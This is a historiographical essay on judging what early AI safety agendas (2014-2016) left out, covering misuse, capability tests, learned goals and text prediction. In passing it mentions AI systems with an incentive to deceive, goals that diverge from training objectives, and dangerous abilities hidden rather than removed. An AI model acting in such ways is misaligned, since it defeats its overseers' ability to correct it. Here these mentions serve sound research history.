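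The defence remains available under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which explicitly covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 8 December 2026. The preamble, in the version from the Council of the European Union (2024), still refers to the most advanced accessible knowledge. Under some conditions, member states may still withhold the defence if they think it gives consumers too little protection.

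The relevant knowledge now includes what became known while the product remained under the manufacturer's control, so a company that can still update its software has to keep up with the science. By analogy, authors who revise an agenda should answer for what they could have known at each revision. The journal version of the Future of Life Institute's priorities therefore has a later cut-off date than the January 2015 text.

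### History without the ending

The historian Herbert Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) is the classic warning against judging the past by the present. He objected to historians who divided people of the past into friends and enemies of progress, depending on whether they seemed to favour the liberties of modern England. For example, he argued that religious freedom came out of a long conflict between Protestants and Catholics, neither of whom had fought for it, so it is a mistake to thank the Protestant reformers for it.

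A critic makes the same mistake by dividing people writing in 2016 into those who saw language models coming and those who did not. Most of them were arguing about something else, so the critic should find out what question a sentence was meant to answer before calling it prescient or mistaken. Butterfield's advice has limits, though, because nobody in 2016 had a list of what the agendas would later seem to lack, and a critic who took no questions from the present could not study omissions at all. The critic may ask a question that arose in 2026 as long as the evidence used to answer it dates from before the cut-off.

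Historians also need standards for claims about what would have happened otherwise. A critic makes such a claim by saying that the authors would have included a problem if they had read more widely. So does a defender who says that an omission would not have mattered if another kind of AI had prevailed. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin propose six criteria for judging these claims:

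- The claim states clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow.
- The steps from the change to the result are consistent with one another and with the change itself.
- The change alters as few well-established historical facts as possible.
- The steps fit well-established theory.
- The steps fit well-established statistical patterns.
- The reasoning has further implications that someone can check against the real world.

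The third criterion, often called the minimal-rewrite rule, does the most to keep counterfactuals plausible. It requires changing as little of the actual history as possible. In June 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped close to an assassin. A historian has to change very little to imagine that the driver knew the right route. Imagining a Habsburg empire without national conflicts means rewriting decades of history, and after so many changes almost anything could follow.

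The second criterion is easy to break when the subject is technology. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued in the 1960s that the United States could have grown nearly as fast without railways, partly because engineers might then have developed motor vehicles sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention good enough to support the claim about earlier cars would also have to explain why nobody had invented the railway. Anyone who imagines AI without successful language models faces a similar objection, because the hardware and methods that helped other kinds of AI might have helped language models too.

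The rule also limits how much a critic may change about the authors. A critic can fairly imagine that they had spent another week in the library or talked to a security researcher, but not that they had a sense of what would matter in 2026, since that was what they lacked.

### A procedure in five steps

These standards suggest the following order of work, which a critic should repeat for each agenda and each omission.

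1. Fix the cut-off date. This is the day on which the agenda, or the version of it under review, came out. Authors finish writing some time before they publish, so a paper from the last few weeks deserves little weight even if it was technically available.

2. Search for accessible statements of the problem. The search should include neighbouring fields, as with the pouring spouts, and use the vocabulary of the time. The critic then asks whether the authors had a realistic chance of coming across each statement, and whether it described the problem itself or only some parts that people put together later. It is best to do this before rereading the agenda.

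3. Read the declared scope. In *Graham*, the justices held the owner of the sprayer patent to the narrow claims that the inventor had accepted in order to get it. Similarly, authors who announce that they will cover only accidents have told readers not to expect a treatment of misuse. Later explanations are worth less. Another patent in the case protected a clamp for ploughs, and its owners argued in court that the clamp let part of the plough flex. The justices were unimpressed, partly because nobody had mentioned flexing to the Patent Office.

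4. Compare the omitted problem with the weakest one included. An agenda has limited space and its readers have limited time, so it is not enough to show that a problem was worth some attention. It has to have been worth more than something already on the list.

5. Run the counterfactual. The critic makes the smallest change to history that would have let the expected kind of AI prevail, and asks whether the omission would still have mattered.

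The steps also make the three verdicts more precise. An omitted problem now counts as a foreseeable blind spot only if it also beats the weakest included item. Even when the authors declared an exclusion, the fourth step can still show that they chose badly. For a paradigm gap, the critic can also ask whether the authors' expectation about AI was reasonable on the evidence of the time. If the omitted problem loses the comparison in the fourth step, the authors were right to leave it out, whatever happened later.

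### Comparing an omission with the weakest item

The fourth step needs a common measure for very different problems. A simple one is

value = probability × harm × research gain ÷ effort

Probability is the chance that the risk will arise, and harm is the damage it would then do. Research gain is the share of that damage that the proposed work can be expected to prevent, over and above what others will prevent anyway. Effort is the amount of work required, for instance in researcher-years. Using *o* for the omitted item and *w* for the weakest included one, the omitted item deserved a place if

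*p*ₒ × *h*ₒ × *g*ₒ ÷ *e*ₒ > *p*w × *h*w × *g*w ÷ *e*w

All eight numbers are estimates that a competent author could have made before the cut-off date.

The research gain is easy to forget but often decides the result. A severe and quite likely risk may still be a poor research problem if nobody can yet build anything to experiment on. The gain is also small if another field is already doing the work, which can be a good reason to leave out a topic such as privacy.

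The formula treats each item separately, although work on one problem may help with another, and a varied list may be worth more than the sum of its items. It also ignores the agenda writers' skills, unless the critic allows for them under effort. Nobody can estimate its eight numbers well. If each is typically off by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the ratio between the two sides is typically off by a factor of about seven (2 to the power of √8). A critic should therefore call an omission a mistake only if the omitted item scores higher by a wide margin.

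### An omission that was right although the risk came true

Suppose the makers of office-cleaning robots once published a research agenda. They left out the risk that strangers would talk a robot into unlocking doors, because no robot could yet hold a conversation. The weakest item on their agenda was damage to furniture.

| Estimate at the cut-off date | Omitted: robots unlock doors for strangers | Weakest included: robots damage furniture |
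|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 40% |
| Harm if it happens | $1,500 million | $200 million |
| Research gain | 1% | 10% |
| Effort | 5 researcher-years | 4 researcher-years |
| Value per researcher-year | $0.15 million | $2 million |

The omitted item has an expected harm of $75 million. Five researcher-years of work would prevent 1% of that, or $0.75 million, which is $0.15 million per researcher-year. The furniture problem is worth about 13 times as much, so the makers were right to prefer it.

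Ten years later, robots can talk, burglars are talking their way into offices, and the furniture is undamaged. A critic who now sets the probability of the first risk at 100% gets a value of $3 million per researcher-year, more than the $2 million for furniture. The omission now looks like a blunder, although nothing about the original decision has changed. The critic may also know which research would have worked, and so overestimate the research gain too.

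To show that the makers were wrong, the critic would have to challenge their estimates as of the cut-off date. If only the probability was wrong, a competent author would have had to put it above 67% rather than at 5%. Smaller errors in both the probability and the research gain would also be enough, since at 20% and 4% the omitted item would have been worth $2.4 million. The question would then be whether evidence from the time supported those two figures, and the burglaries themselves do very little to answer it.

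An agenda can look mistaken in hindsight even if the estimates behind it were correct. If researchers correctly gave 20 independent risks a 5% chance each and left them all out of their agenda, the chance that at least one would come true was 64%. Critics would then write about that one and forget the other 19.

### One correct prediction among a hundred

Finding someone who predicted the risk proves little on its own. Suppose a critic finds a 2015 blog post that accurately describes a risk missing from a 2016 agenda. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that in 2015 people published 100 predictions about AI that were equally serious, easy to find and well argued, and that three came true.

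A reader in 2016 could not tell the three from the other 97, so each deserved a probability of about 3%. If the agenda had had room for five more items, picked at random from the hundred, it would have had a 5% chance of including the one the critic found and about a 14% chance of including at least one of the three. The blog post shows that the idea was accessible, which matters for the second step of the procedure. The fourth step requires a probability, which also depends on the failed predictions.

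Ignoring the critic's blog post was a more serious lapse if its prediction stood out at the time. Suppose ten of the hundred predictions, including the critic's, came with experimental results, and two of those ten came true, compared with one of the other 90. A prediction with experimental results then had a 20% chance of coming true, and one without had about a 1% chance. Authors who picked five of the ten at random would have had a 78% chance of including at least one that came true.

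But the critic has to choose the distinguishing feature before checking which predictions succeeded. Otherwise the critic can always find something that sets the successful predictions apart, even something as irrelevant as the use of more graphs.

Failed predictions are difficult to count fairly. People quote successful predictions for years, while failed ones disappear along with the websites that carried them, so a search today will find too few failures. Some predictions from 2015 have no result yet and belong in a separate count. Others are so vague that a generous reader could count them as correct whatever happened. A critic who cannot count every prediction can take a sample, such as all those posted on one forum in a particular month, as long as the critic picks the month before reading any of them.

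## What the authors said about their scope, then and later

Reading the declared scope, the third step of the procedure, takes some care because authors make two different kinds of statement about it. Some are choices of topic, such as Amodei and colleagues' decision to write about accidents, which can be unwise but not false. Others are assumptions about the world that could be false, such as the same authors' belief that systems that only give advice can do little harm. Stating an assumption openly doesn't excuse authors who had good reason to doubt it.

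### What they chose to write about

Amodei and colleagues "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but say their paper is about something else. Near the end they pose a one-line question about each of six related topics: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. Public discussion of accidents had focused on extreme scenarios with superintelligent agents. Amodei and colleagues thought this could lead to needless speculation, so they picked problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once.

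Soares and Fallenstein explain their choices at greater length than the other authors. They expect smarter-than-human systems to eventually do much of the research themselves, so they look for work that people cannot safely hand over. Their main example is corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction, since nobody should leave it to a machine with an incentive to deceive. But they would leave computer vision and language processing to the machines, which would have reason to improve these tools anyway. They also want topics where progress is possible now, where few others are working, and which help to make AI safe rather than merely intelligent. They leave out program verification, the mathematical proof that software does what it should, because many people already study it.

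At the end of their discussion of value learning, they ask whose interests a superintelligence should serve. They warn that total control over one would give a few people unprecedented power, and then "largely leave the philosophical questions aside". So they named one kind of misuse, by the people in charge, but set it aside. Calling it philosophical seems odd, though, because keeping a small group from seizing power is also a problem of politics and security.

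In a review published in spring 2015, MIRI presented such choices as a division of labour. It acknowledged that forecasting, politics and nearer-term AI systems posed problems, and said it had chosen to specialise in aligning superintelligence. Other organisations, including FLI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were better placed to reach the public, funders and policymakers. MIRI had just grown from one full-time technical researcher to four, so it had to leave most things out.

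The other two agendas mainly say that their lists are incomplete. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* opens by warning that its examples are by no means exhaustive. Taylor and colleagues say the same of their eight topics, refer readers to the other three agendas for more, and add that their problems address only the long-term concerns that people can predict. These disclaimers are honest, but they do little to defend the agendas. A declared exclusion has to name the problem, because otherwise a general remark that the list is incomplete would excuse every omission.

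### MIRI's answer to the charge of irrelevance

Soares and Fallenstein titled one section of their agenda "What If This Work is Irrelevant?" and answered the question in one paragraph. They wrote that any work done in advance may turn out to be useless, but that the alternative to starting now was trying to produce all the theory at the last minute. They had found open questions on which progress seemed possible, and thought it prudent to begin.

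This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks it is too early to work on AI safety at all. It doesn't answer a critic who thinks the researchers should have worked on something else, because it compares their research with waiting, not with other research.

Soares and Fallenstein give a better answer in their argument about chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search all of it, but with that description, designers of practical chess programs know what they are trying to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence, which they thought would be useful whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred.

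If they were right, it would hardly matter that they had not foreseen language models. But the argument works best when people design the shortcuts themselves, as they did for chess programs. When training finds the shortcuts, developers may be able to use a theory of the ideal to work out what they want, but not to check whether they have got it. Soares and Fallenstein saw part of this danger. They wrote that poorly understood shortcuts might be enough to produce a superintelligence, which would be unlikely to be aligned with human interests. That may be true, but it left their agenda with little help for anyone who had to make such a system safer anyway. MIRI's second agenda, which assumed that advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of the time, was a way of filling this gap.

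### Assumptions about the world

Amodei and colleagues consider RL agents and supervised learning systems "sufficient to illustrate the issues we have in mind" and expect similar issues with other kinds of AI. This claim covers only the problems they had already thought of, and it leaves open whether another kind of AI would bring problems of its own.

Their assumption about advice is riskier. They write that systems that simply make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". They contrast these with machines that run industrial processes, whose mistakes people may be unable to correct. The reasoning works for accidents, because a person can usually reject a bad recommendation, but it fails when the person wants to do harm. Their decision to write only about accidents therefore made the assumption look safer than it was.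 Together, the decision and the assumption left machines that mainly talk largely outside their scope.

The authors had some reason to doubt this even in 2016. In their section on unfamiliar situations, they imagine a program that gives a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it. But they qualified their sentence with "typically" and "relatively", and speech systems at the time mostly transcribed what people said. A fair criticism of the sentence would quote both qualifications.

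Taylor and colleagues came closer than any of the others to describing a modern chatbot. They imagined a system that answers questions posed in ordinary language as a particular person would, after training on many of that person's earlier answers. They hoped such imitation would be safe but doubted it would work for hard tasks. To imitate an engineer designing a new jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering itself.

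They also proposed training methods. In one, a second network learns to distinguish the system's answers from the human's, and the system learns to produce answers that the second network mistakes for the human's. None of their proposals involved predicting enormous amounts of text by millions of different writers. They saw imitation as a way to make a capable system safe, though it might also make the system much less capable. They did not expect imitation to be the source of its abilities. But they presented their doubts as doubts and called for research to settle them, which is about as much as could fairly be expected.

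The assumption in MIRI's first agenda is harder to spot because it appears as a reason for choosing topics. If intelligent machines are going to improve language processing for us, they must become intelligent while their grasp of language still needs improvement. Soares and Fallenstein do not defend this order of events and probably did not think of it as a prediction.

### Did anyone else have the problem in hand?

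Leaving a problem out of an agenda is defensible if the omission was declared, the reason for it was sound, and somebody else was dealing with the problem. MIRI's decision to leave out program verification easily meets this standard. Russell and colleagues cover the subject at length and point to achievements such as seL4, an operating system core that researchers had checked mathematically against a formal specification.

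Misuse is much less well covered. In their list of neighbouring topics, Amodei and colleagues cite only one work on abuse, compared with six each on fairness and security, four each on transparency and policy, and two on privacy. They also cite that one work in their introduction, for the military implications of autonomous systems. The list is only a quick sketch, but its references suggest that they knew of hardly anyone working on the problem they were leaving to others. MIRI's division of labour doesn't fill the gap, since the tasks it credits to the other organisations are mostly outreach and policy.

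Since each agenda could refer to the others, it is fair to read all four together. The following table gives the passage that comes closest to each of the six test cases.

| Test case | Closest passage | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction as a route to general AI | Taylor and colleagues ask how to train a system to answer questions as a person would | The possibility that such training produces general ability |
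| Learned goals that differ from the training objective | Soares and Fallenstein describe a system that learns from pictures of happy people to build smiling dolls | The same mistake in a system trained on a correct reward |
| Deliberate misuse | Russell and colleagues ask about terrorists with autonomous weapons and want research on preventing harm from cyberattacks | Ordinary users of a general assistant who want to do harm |
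| Measurement of dangerous capabilities | Russell and colleagues mention secure test-beds for systems "at a variety of capability levels" | Any method of finding out what a system could do |
| Safety training that later training removes | Russell and colleagues discuss how to verify systems that modify themselves | Other people modifying the system |
| Moral status of AI systems | Soares and Fallenstein mention the interests of "perhaps all sentient life" | Whether an AI system could have such interests |

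The agendas covered the second case best. The smiling dolls are a clear example of a system learning the wrong goal from data that fit two goals equally well, and both MIRI agendas made detecting such ambiguities a research problem. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with an old story about an army network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had actually learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones.

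Nobody treated text prediction, measurement, the removal of safety training or moral status as a research problem, or explicitly excluded the last three. The remark about sentient life comes closest to excluding moral status, but it concerns whom a superintelligence should serve and does not mention machines that might themselves deserve consideration. The authors therefore cannot defend these three omissions by citing their declared scope, only by citing what they could have known or the kind of AI they expected.

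In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) compare the four agendas and a later one from 2018. Critch had also co-written MIRI's second agenda. They note that none of these documents directly discusses existential risk, by which they mean human extinction. They also find that only Russell and colleagues deal with systems that serve several people or groups at once, and that Amodei and colleagues concentrate on accidents, while ARCHES also covers deliberate deployment of destructive AI and races between developers.

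They suggest several reasons why technical researchers wrote so little about extinction. Computer scientists did not usually write about the harm their work might do. The subject had a reputation as science fiction, which put some academics off. Most of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, so it is natural to explain it with smaller examples. That last reason matches what Amodei and colleagues said in 2016 about avoiding extreme scenarios, so those researchers openly declared the omission.

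Two of the 29 research directions that Critch and Krueger propose resemble cases in the table. One is to stop people from modifying AI systems in ways that make them unsafe. The other is to work out what resources a group would need to build an AI system that humanity could not control, so that outsiders know when to inspect the group. Critch and Krueger say they avoid assumptions about which types of AI will be dangerous, and neither proposal depends on language models. This makes it harder to attribute these two omissions to the rise of language models alone. But they wrote four years after the last of the early agendas, so their work doesn't prove that the ideas were easy to think of in 2016.

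### Failures that don't fit the definition of an accident

Critics have also objected to the choice of accidents as a topic. Raji and Dobbe argue that focusing on unintended harm directs attention to the machine and its designer, while many real failures come from the company, the users or the pressure to make money.

In the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, the car did not recognise the truck in front of it and gave no warning. The driver could have taken over at any time, which is the kind of safeguard researchers call safe interruptibility. It didn't help because, as in the Uber crash, people failed to use it properly. The driver had come to rely on the automation and was not ready to act. Investigators criticised the way the car monitored the driver's attention, which depended on how the driver handled the steering wheel.

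Netflix released customers' film ratings for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve its recommendations, and a lawsuit over the exposure of private information followed in 2009. Raji and Dobbe treat this exposure as a side effect that the company had little reason to avoid, since it gained from better recommendations while its customers bore the risk. They also point to the hidden burdens of building AI systems, such as the poorly paid work of labeling disturbing images and the energy used in training.

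Raji and Dobbe's last case is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a hospital in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained the system on guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. The case doesn't refute the claim that systems that only give advice can do little harm. By Raji and Dobbe's account, the project ended before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on a patient, so the main loss was money. They also link the project's end to the system's failure to adapt to a discovery made in 2018, but the source they cite for the end dates from 2017.

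Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study engineering mistakes as well as design flaws, test their lists of problems against real cases, and give everyone affected by a system a say in what counts as safe.

Amodei and colleagues can answer some of this. They also considered people other than the designer. In their section on side effects, they write that the real aim is to avoid harming the interests of others, and that a side effect everybody likes is no problem. Their proposed remedies would not have helped Netflix's customers, because Netflix released the ratings on purpose. But their subject was accidents, which excludes a deliberate release, and they had explicitly left privacy to another field that already existed.

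The best reply on the car crashes comes from another agenda, which Russell and colleagues published before the Tesla crash. They call automated vehicles a test-bed for human control, recommend research on how a car and its driver should hand control to each other, and cite earlier work on people and automation. Readers who followed the references in *Concrete Problems* would have found this agenda, so the division of labour worked in this case.

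The criticism about engineering practice has no equally good reply. The 2016 definition of accidents includes those caused by "other machine learning-related implementation errors", so careless building and testing fall at least partly within the declared scope. Yet all five research problems concern how a system learns and what it is trying to achieve. Raji and Dobbe have therefore found a gap within the declared scope, which is more serious than a gap outside it.

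### What two of the authors added in 2021

Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, two of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, later helped to write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). *Unsolved Problems* presents a "revised and expanded collection of concrete problems" and claims the benefit of five years of hindsight. It groups the problems under four headings. Robustness means coping with rare events and attackers. Monitoring means finding out what a system can do and how people are using it. Alignment means giving systems good objectives. External safety covers the surroundings in which AI systems run, such as insecure computer networks.

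Several of the test cases now appear in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. In its section on monitoring, the paper points out that larger versions of GPT-3 could do arithmetic without being specifically trained to. After another model was released, users discovered that its pictures improved if they added "generated by Unreal Engine" (a video-game program) to their requests. The paper therefore urges large research groups to scan their models for dangerous abilities, and suggests a constantly updated set of tests for abilities such as carrying out malicious instructions or writing convincing falsehoods.

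Misuse, previously listed as a topic for other researchers, is now part of the agenda. Hendrycks and colleagues propose methods of detecting users who use AI for manipulation, weapons research or cyberattacks, and warn that hacking could become much easier if someone fine-tuned a model for it. They fear that attackers may gain the advantage, whereas Russell and colleagues had thought that, from the viewpoint of cryptography, defenders seemed to have it.

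The later paper also covers learned goals, noting that a system's written objective is not necessarily the one it pursues in practice. It doesn't discuss the removal of safety training, but it mentions a related worry, that a dangerous ability may seem to be gone when it is only hidden. It still omits the moral status of AI systems. Privacy and fairness remain outside its scope, though its authors "strongly support" work on them, in almost the same words as in 2016.

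Hendrycks and colleagues say that unexpected abilities in large pretrained models are a new problem caused by recent progress. This supports the view that the lack of capability tests in 2016 was largely a paradigm gap, at least for tests of abilities that nobody had trained for.

They offer no such explanation for misuse, and it would be hard to find one, because *Concrete Problems* had already named it. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei also co-wrote a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, more than two years before GPT-3. So at least two of the paper's six authors thought misuse was worth a long study before language models became powerful, which counts against the idea that only GPT-3 could have drawn their attention to it. It doesn't prove that they should have included misuse in 2016, since they may have had good reasons to write about other problems first.

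The 2016 assumption that RL agents and supervised learning would illustrate the important issues held up well for some problems. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) says that it extends the 2016 themes in robustness and in parts of alignment, and it applies them to language models without much difficulty. The revised list is limited evidence about the other problems, because four of the six original authors did not take part, and adding a problem in 2021 does not amount to admitting that leaving it out in 2016 was a mistake.

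### What MIRI had expected

In 2023 people began to argue about whether MIRI's researchers had been wrong about human values. The occasion was GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that followed instructions sensibly and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Matthew Barnett set out the case against MIRI in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. It is easy to misread, because it depends on keeping three abilities apart:

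- understanding what people value;
- stating it in a form that others can read and use, so that one can ask whether an outcome is good and get a reliable answer;
- caring about it, in the sense of acting on it.

Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected advanced AI to lack the first, and does not claim that GPT-4 has the third. The dispute is about the second, which Barnett says MIRI's researchers used to describe as a hard problem. Barnett argues that since GPT-4 now does it nearly as well as an ordinary person, they should consider alignment somewhat easier than they did before.

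Barnett supports this with quotations. In a 2016 paper, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out everything else Mickey cared about. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in an older essay, in which a careless genie grants a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building by throwing her out.

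Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger reply, in Barnett's admittedly caricatured summary, that critics have misunderstood the argument, which was always about getting an AI to care. Barnett also quotes a similar statement from Soares, who has "long said" that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and that choosing the target is the smaller part.

The 2014 agenda can settle some of this. In its opening pages, Soares and Fallenstein list the reliable pursuit of goals and the formal specification of good goals as separate challenges. In the passage about contraceptives, they say that it isn't enough for a system to work out what its designers want, which supports MIRI's account. A few lines later, they write that spelling out the designers' full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", which supports Barnett's. So MIRI was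 worried about both difficulties from the start.

It is not clear from the agenda which of the two challenges Soares and Fallenstein thought was harder. Four of its six topics concern reliable reasoning because, they explain, that challenge offered the most questions researchers could work on at the time. Readers have to rely on what Soares said later for their view of the relative difficulty.

Barnett's conclusion about the present is also open to question. GPT-4 may judge ordinary cases well and still fail when another powerful system searches for outcomes that it scores highly. Taylor and colleagues described this problem in 2016, noting that a system told to produce whatever a trained classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver may produce something very strange. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about learned measures of human values. A model that answers moral questions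 well is therefore a real advance on the second ability, but how far it reduces the danger depends on how hard other systems search for outcomes that it wrongly scores highly.

In one of Barnett's footnotes, Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict AI would achieve GPT-3 or GPT-4 levels" of language ability so early, before it could match people in general science. Barnett guesses that this is partly why specifying objectives looked so hard to MIRI's researchers. If machines only learn to understand language just before they become dangerous, nobody will have time to use that understanding to make them safe.

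### Why old documents are better evidence than memory

Bensinger's and Soares's statements are both recollections, which hindsight can distort, but Bensinger's deserves more trust. Soares's happens to make Soares's earlier work look better, whereas Bensinger's is an admission of error and agrees with documents from before the cut-off date. In 2010 somebody remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." The 2014 agenda's plan to leave language processing to intelligent machines is consistent with that view.

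Even people with no obvious motive to misrepresent the agendas get details wrong. Critch and Krueger write that both MIRI agendas fail to address the modelling of human cognition. But the first agenda lists modelling a system's human operators as a technical problem, and the second, which Critch co-wrote, discusses whether a system would need a psychological model of the person it imitates. Perhaps they meant that neither agenda goes into the subject deeply enough, but a critic who relied on their summary would wrongly accuse both agendas of omitting it. Barnett attributes the passage about contraceptives to MIRI's 2017 agenda, although nearly the same words had appeared in 2014. That three-year difference can matter a great deal in an argument about who expected what and when.

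Authors write for an audience, so their papers are an incomplete record of what they thought. Amodei and colleagues wanted to persuade machine-learning researchers who were tired of hearing about superintelligence, so the absence of extreme scenarios from their paper is weak evidence of how much they privately worried about them. If authors did not record at the time why they left something out, only they can explain it. Their explanations are worth asking for, but a critic should use them mainly to decide where to look for evidence, and give them full weight only when an old email, draft or blog post confirms them.

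## What had been published or discussed by the end of 2016

The next step is to search for statements of each problem that the authors could realistically have found. The search will take longest for text prediction and learned goals, because people had written about both for years, often under other names.

### The charge in *Simulators*

In the essay *Simulators*, janus charges safety researchers with neglecting the perfect text predictor. Janus also reports knowing of no explicit discussion of perfect text prediction from before GPT, the series of language models that OpenAI began in 2018, except for a consensus among Wikipedia editors that understanding language is as hard as AI in general. The earliest discussion janus could name was a short 2019 forum post about GPT-2.

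Both claims concern what a language model would need to be able to do if its predictions kept improving. Knowing that "milk" often follows "cow" improves predictions a little, but predicting the last line of a proof takes some mathematics, and predicting the next remark in a quarrel takes some idea of what each person wants. Janus concludes that a good enough predictor would hold conversations, write programs and pass for human.

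Janus cites two documents to show that even specialists missed this. In May 2015 Andrej Karpathy, then finishing a doctorate at Stanford, published a blog post called *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*. He had trained small networks to produce text one character at a time, and they wrote passable nonsense in the style of Shakespeare. In one passage, a clown correctly addresses a lord as "sir". When Janus later asked, Karpathy said the thought of such networks becoming really good had not come up at the time.

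The other document is *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, which Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google published in February 2016. They cut perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, from 51.3 to 30.0 on a standard test. They also reported that their best models were the largest that would fit in a graphics chip's memory. Yet they valued better language models mainly for speech recognition and translation. Amodei and Olah worked in the same Google research group when they wrote *Concrete Problems* and could easily have read the paper, but it did not describe language modeling as a route to general AI.

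The charge is easier to test after splitting it into three claims that people could accept or reject separately:

- predicting text perfectly would amount to intelligence;
- training networks on text is a practical way of getting there;
- a powerful predictor would bring safety problems of its own.

### Perfect prediction and the imitation game

In 1999, Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, argued that prediction and intelligence are equivalent. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page paper in the proceedings of a large AI conference, he set out to show that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which.

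A program that compresses a file has to predict its contents, because it gives short codes to likely strings and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a string with probability *P* is log₂(1/*P*) bits long, so a string with a one-in-eight chance gets three bits. A computer can easily turn probabilities into codes, but finding the probabilities is hard because it requires working out, for example, that people write "roses are red" much more often than "roses are rod".

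Mahoney spelled out the link to conversation in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a web page last updated in July 2009. Suppose that a machine can calculate the probability *P*(*s*) that people would produce any string *s*, including whole dialogues. Given a dialogue that ends in a question *q*, it can then calculate how likely a person is to give the answer *a*:

*P*(*a* given *q*) = *P*(*q* followed by *a*) ÷ *P*(*q*)

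If the machine picks its answers with these probabilities, they have the same distribution as a person's answers, and the judge cannot tell the two apart. This assumes that everyone speaks alike and that the judge notices every deviation, but Mahoney points out that dropping either assumption only makes the machine's task easier. A base model of the 2020s continues a conversation in roughly the same way.

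The 1999 paper adds that a machine can pass the test without being a perfect predictor. Let *L* be the probabilities of a human's answers, *M* the machine's, and *J* those that the judge expects from a human. The judge's average surprise at answers drawn from *M* is

*H* = −Σ *M*(*x*) log₂ *J*(*x*)

and the machine wins if this is lower than the judge's average surprise at the human. Suppose that people asked to describe roses say "red" 60% of the time, "flowers" 30% and "thorny" 10%, and that the judge expects exactly this. The human then surprises the judge by 1.30 bits per answer on average. A machine that always says "red" scores only 0.74 bits, so it seems more human than the human.

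The same trick fails in compression. A program that gave "red" a probability of 100% would have no code for the other answers. One that gave it 90%, and 5% to each of the others, would need 1.82 bits per answer, while one that used the true probabilities would need 1.30. Only the true probabilities give the shortest codes, so the best possible compressor needs more information than a successful impostor does.

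The comparison with the Turing test is weaker than the algebra, because a real judge might grow suspicious of somebody who never says anything unexpected. Another objection is that people understand language but compress it badly. Mahoney replies that people are good at telling likely sentences from unlikely ones, but can't assign exact probabilities and reproduce them identically later, which decompression requires.

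Most of the agendas' authors had probably not read a one-page paper from 1999, but they could have met the idea elsewhere. Mahoney's page describes a 2000 proof by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter about an agent that seeks reward in an unknown environment. The agent's best policy is to assume that the environment is controlled by the shortest program consistent with everything observed so far. Finding such a program is also the ideal form of compression. MIRI's researchers knew this work well, and Soares and Fallenstein discuss Hutter's ideal agent in their section on realistic world models. They had therefore accepted that good prediction is a large part of intelligence. But in Hutter's theory, prediction serves an agent with a goal, and the theory does not describe a predictor sold on its own.

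Machine-learning researchers had explicitly discussed the idea in their own literature by 2011. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011) wrote that reaching the limit of text compression requires an understanding "equivalent to intelligence", a phrase they took from Hutter. They added that beyond a certain point a model can only improve by understanding what the text means. The paper appeared at one of the field's main conferences, seven years before the first GPT. Ilya Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI with John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Geoffrey Hinton signed FLI's letter.

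So janus's bolder claim is slightly wrong. Sutskever and colleagues introduced the remark with "more speculatively" and wrote two sentences about it. The practical uses they gave for their work were compressing files and making typing easier for people with physical disabilities.

### Was training on text expected to work?

Theoretical results about a perfect predictor are of little use unless someone can build a program that comes close to one. In the early 1950s, Claude Shannon estimated from experiments in which people guessed the next letter that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. A program that predicts as well as people should reach about that range. In 1999 Mahoney tried seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Far from the Madding Crowd*. The best needed 1.86 bits per character for the first book and 1.94 for the second.

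Mahoney also scrambled the text by swapping letters within words, whole words, or phrases. The better compression programs lost more of their advantage on the scrambled text, which suggests that they had learned some vocabulary and grammar. But a decade later Mahoney wrote that the common compression programs still modelled nothing beyond single words.

Neural networks were catching up by then. Sutskever and colleagues trained one for five days on eight graphics processors, using about 100 megabytes of text. It produced plausible new words such as "un-ameliary" and closed a bracket some 30 characters after opening it. They had not expected text of this quality. The network still compressed text less well than a conventional program with built-in knowledge of words.

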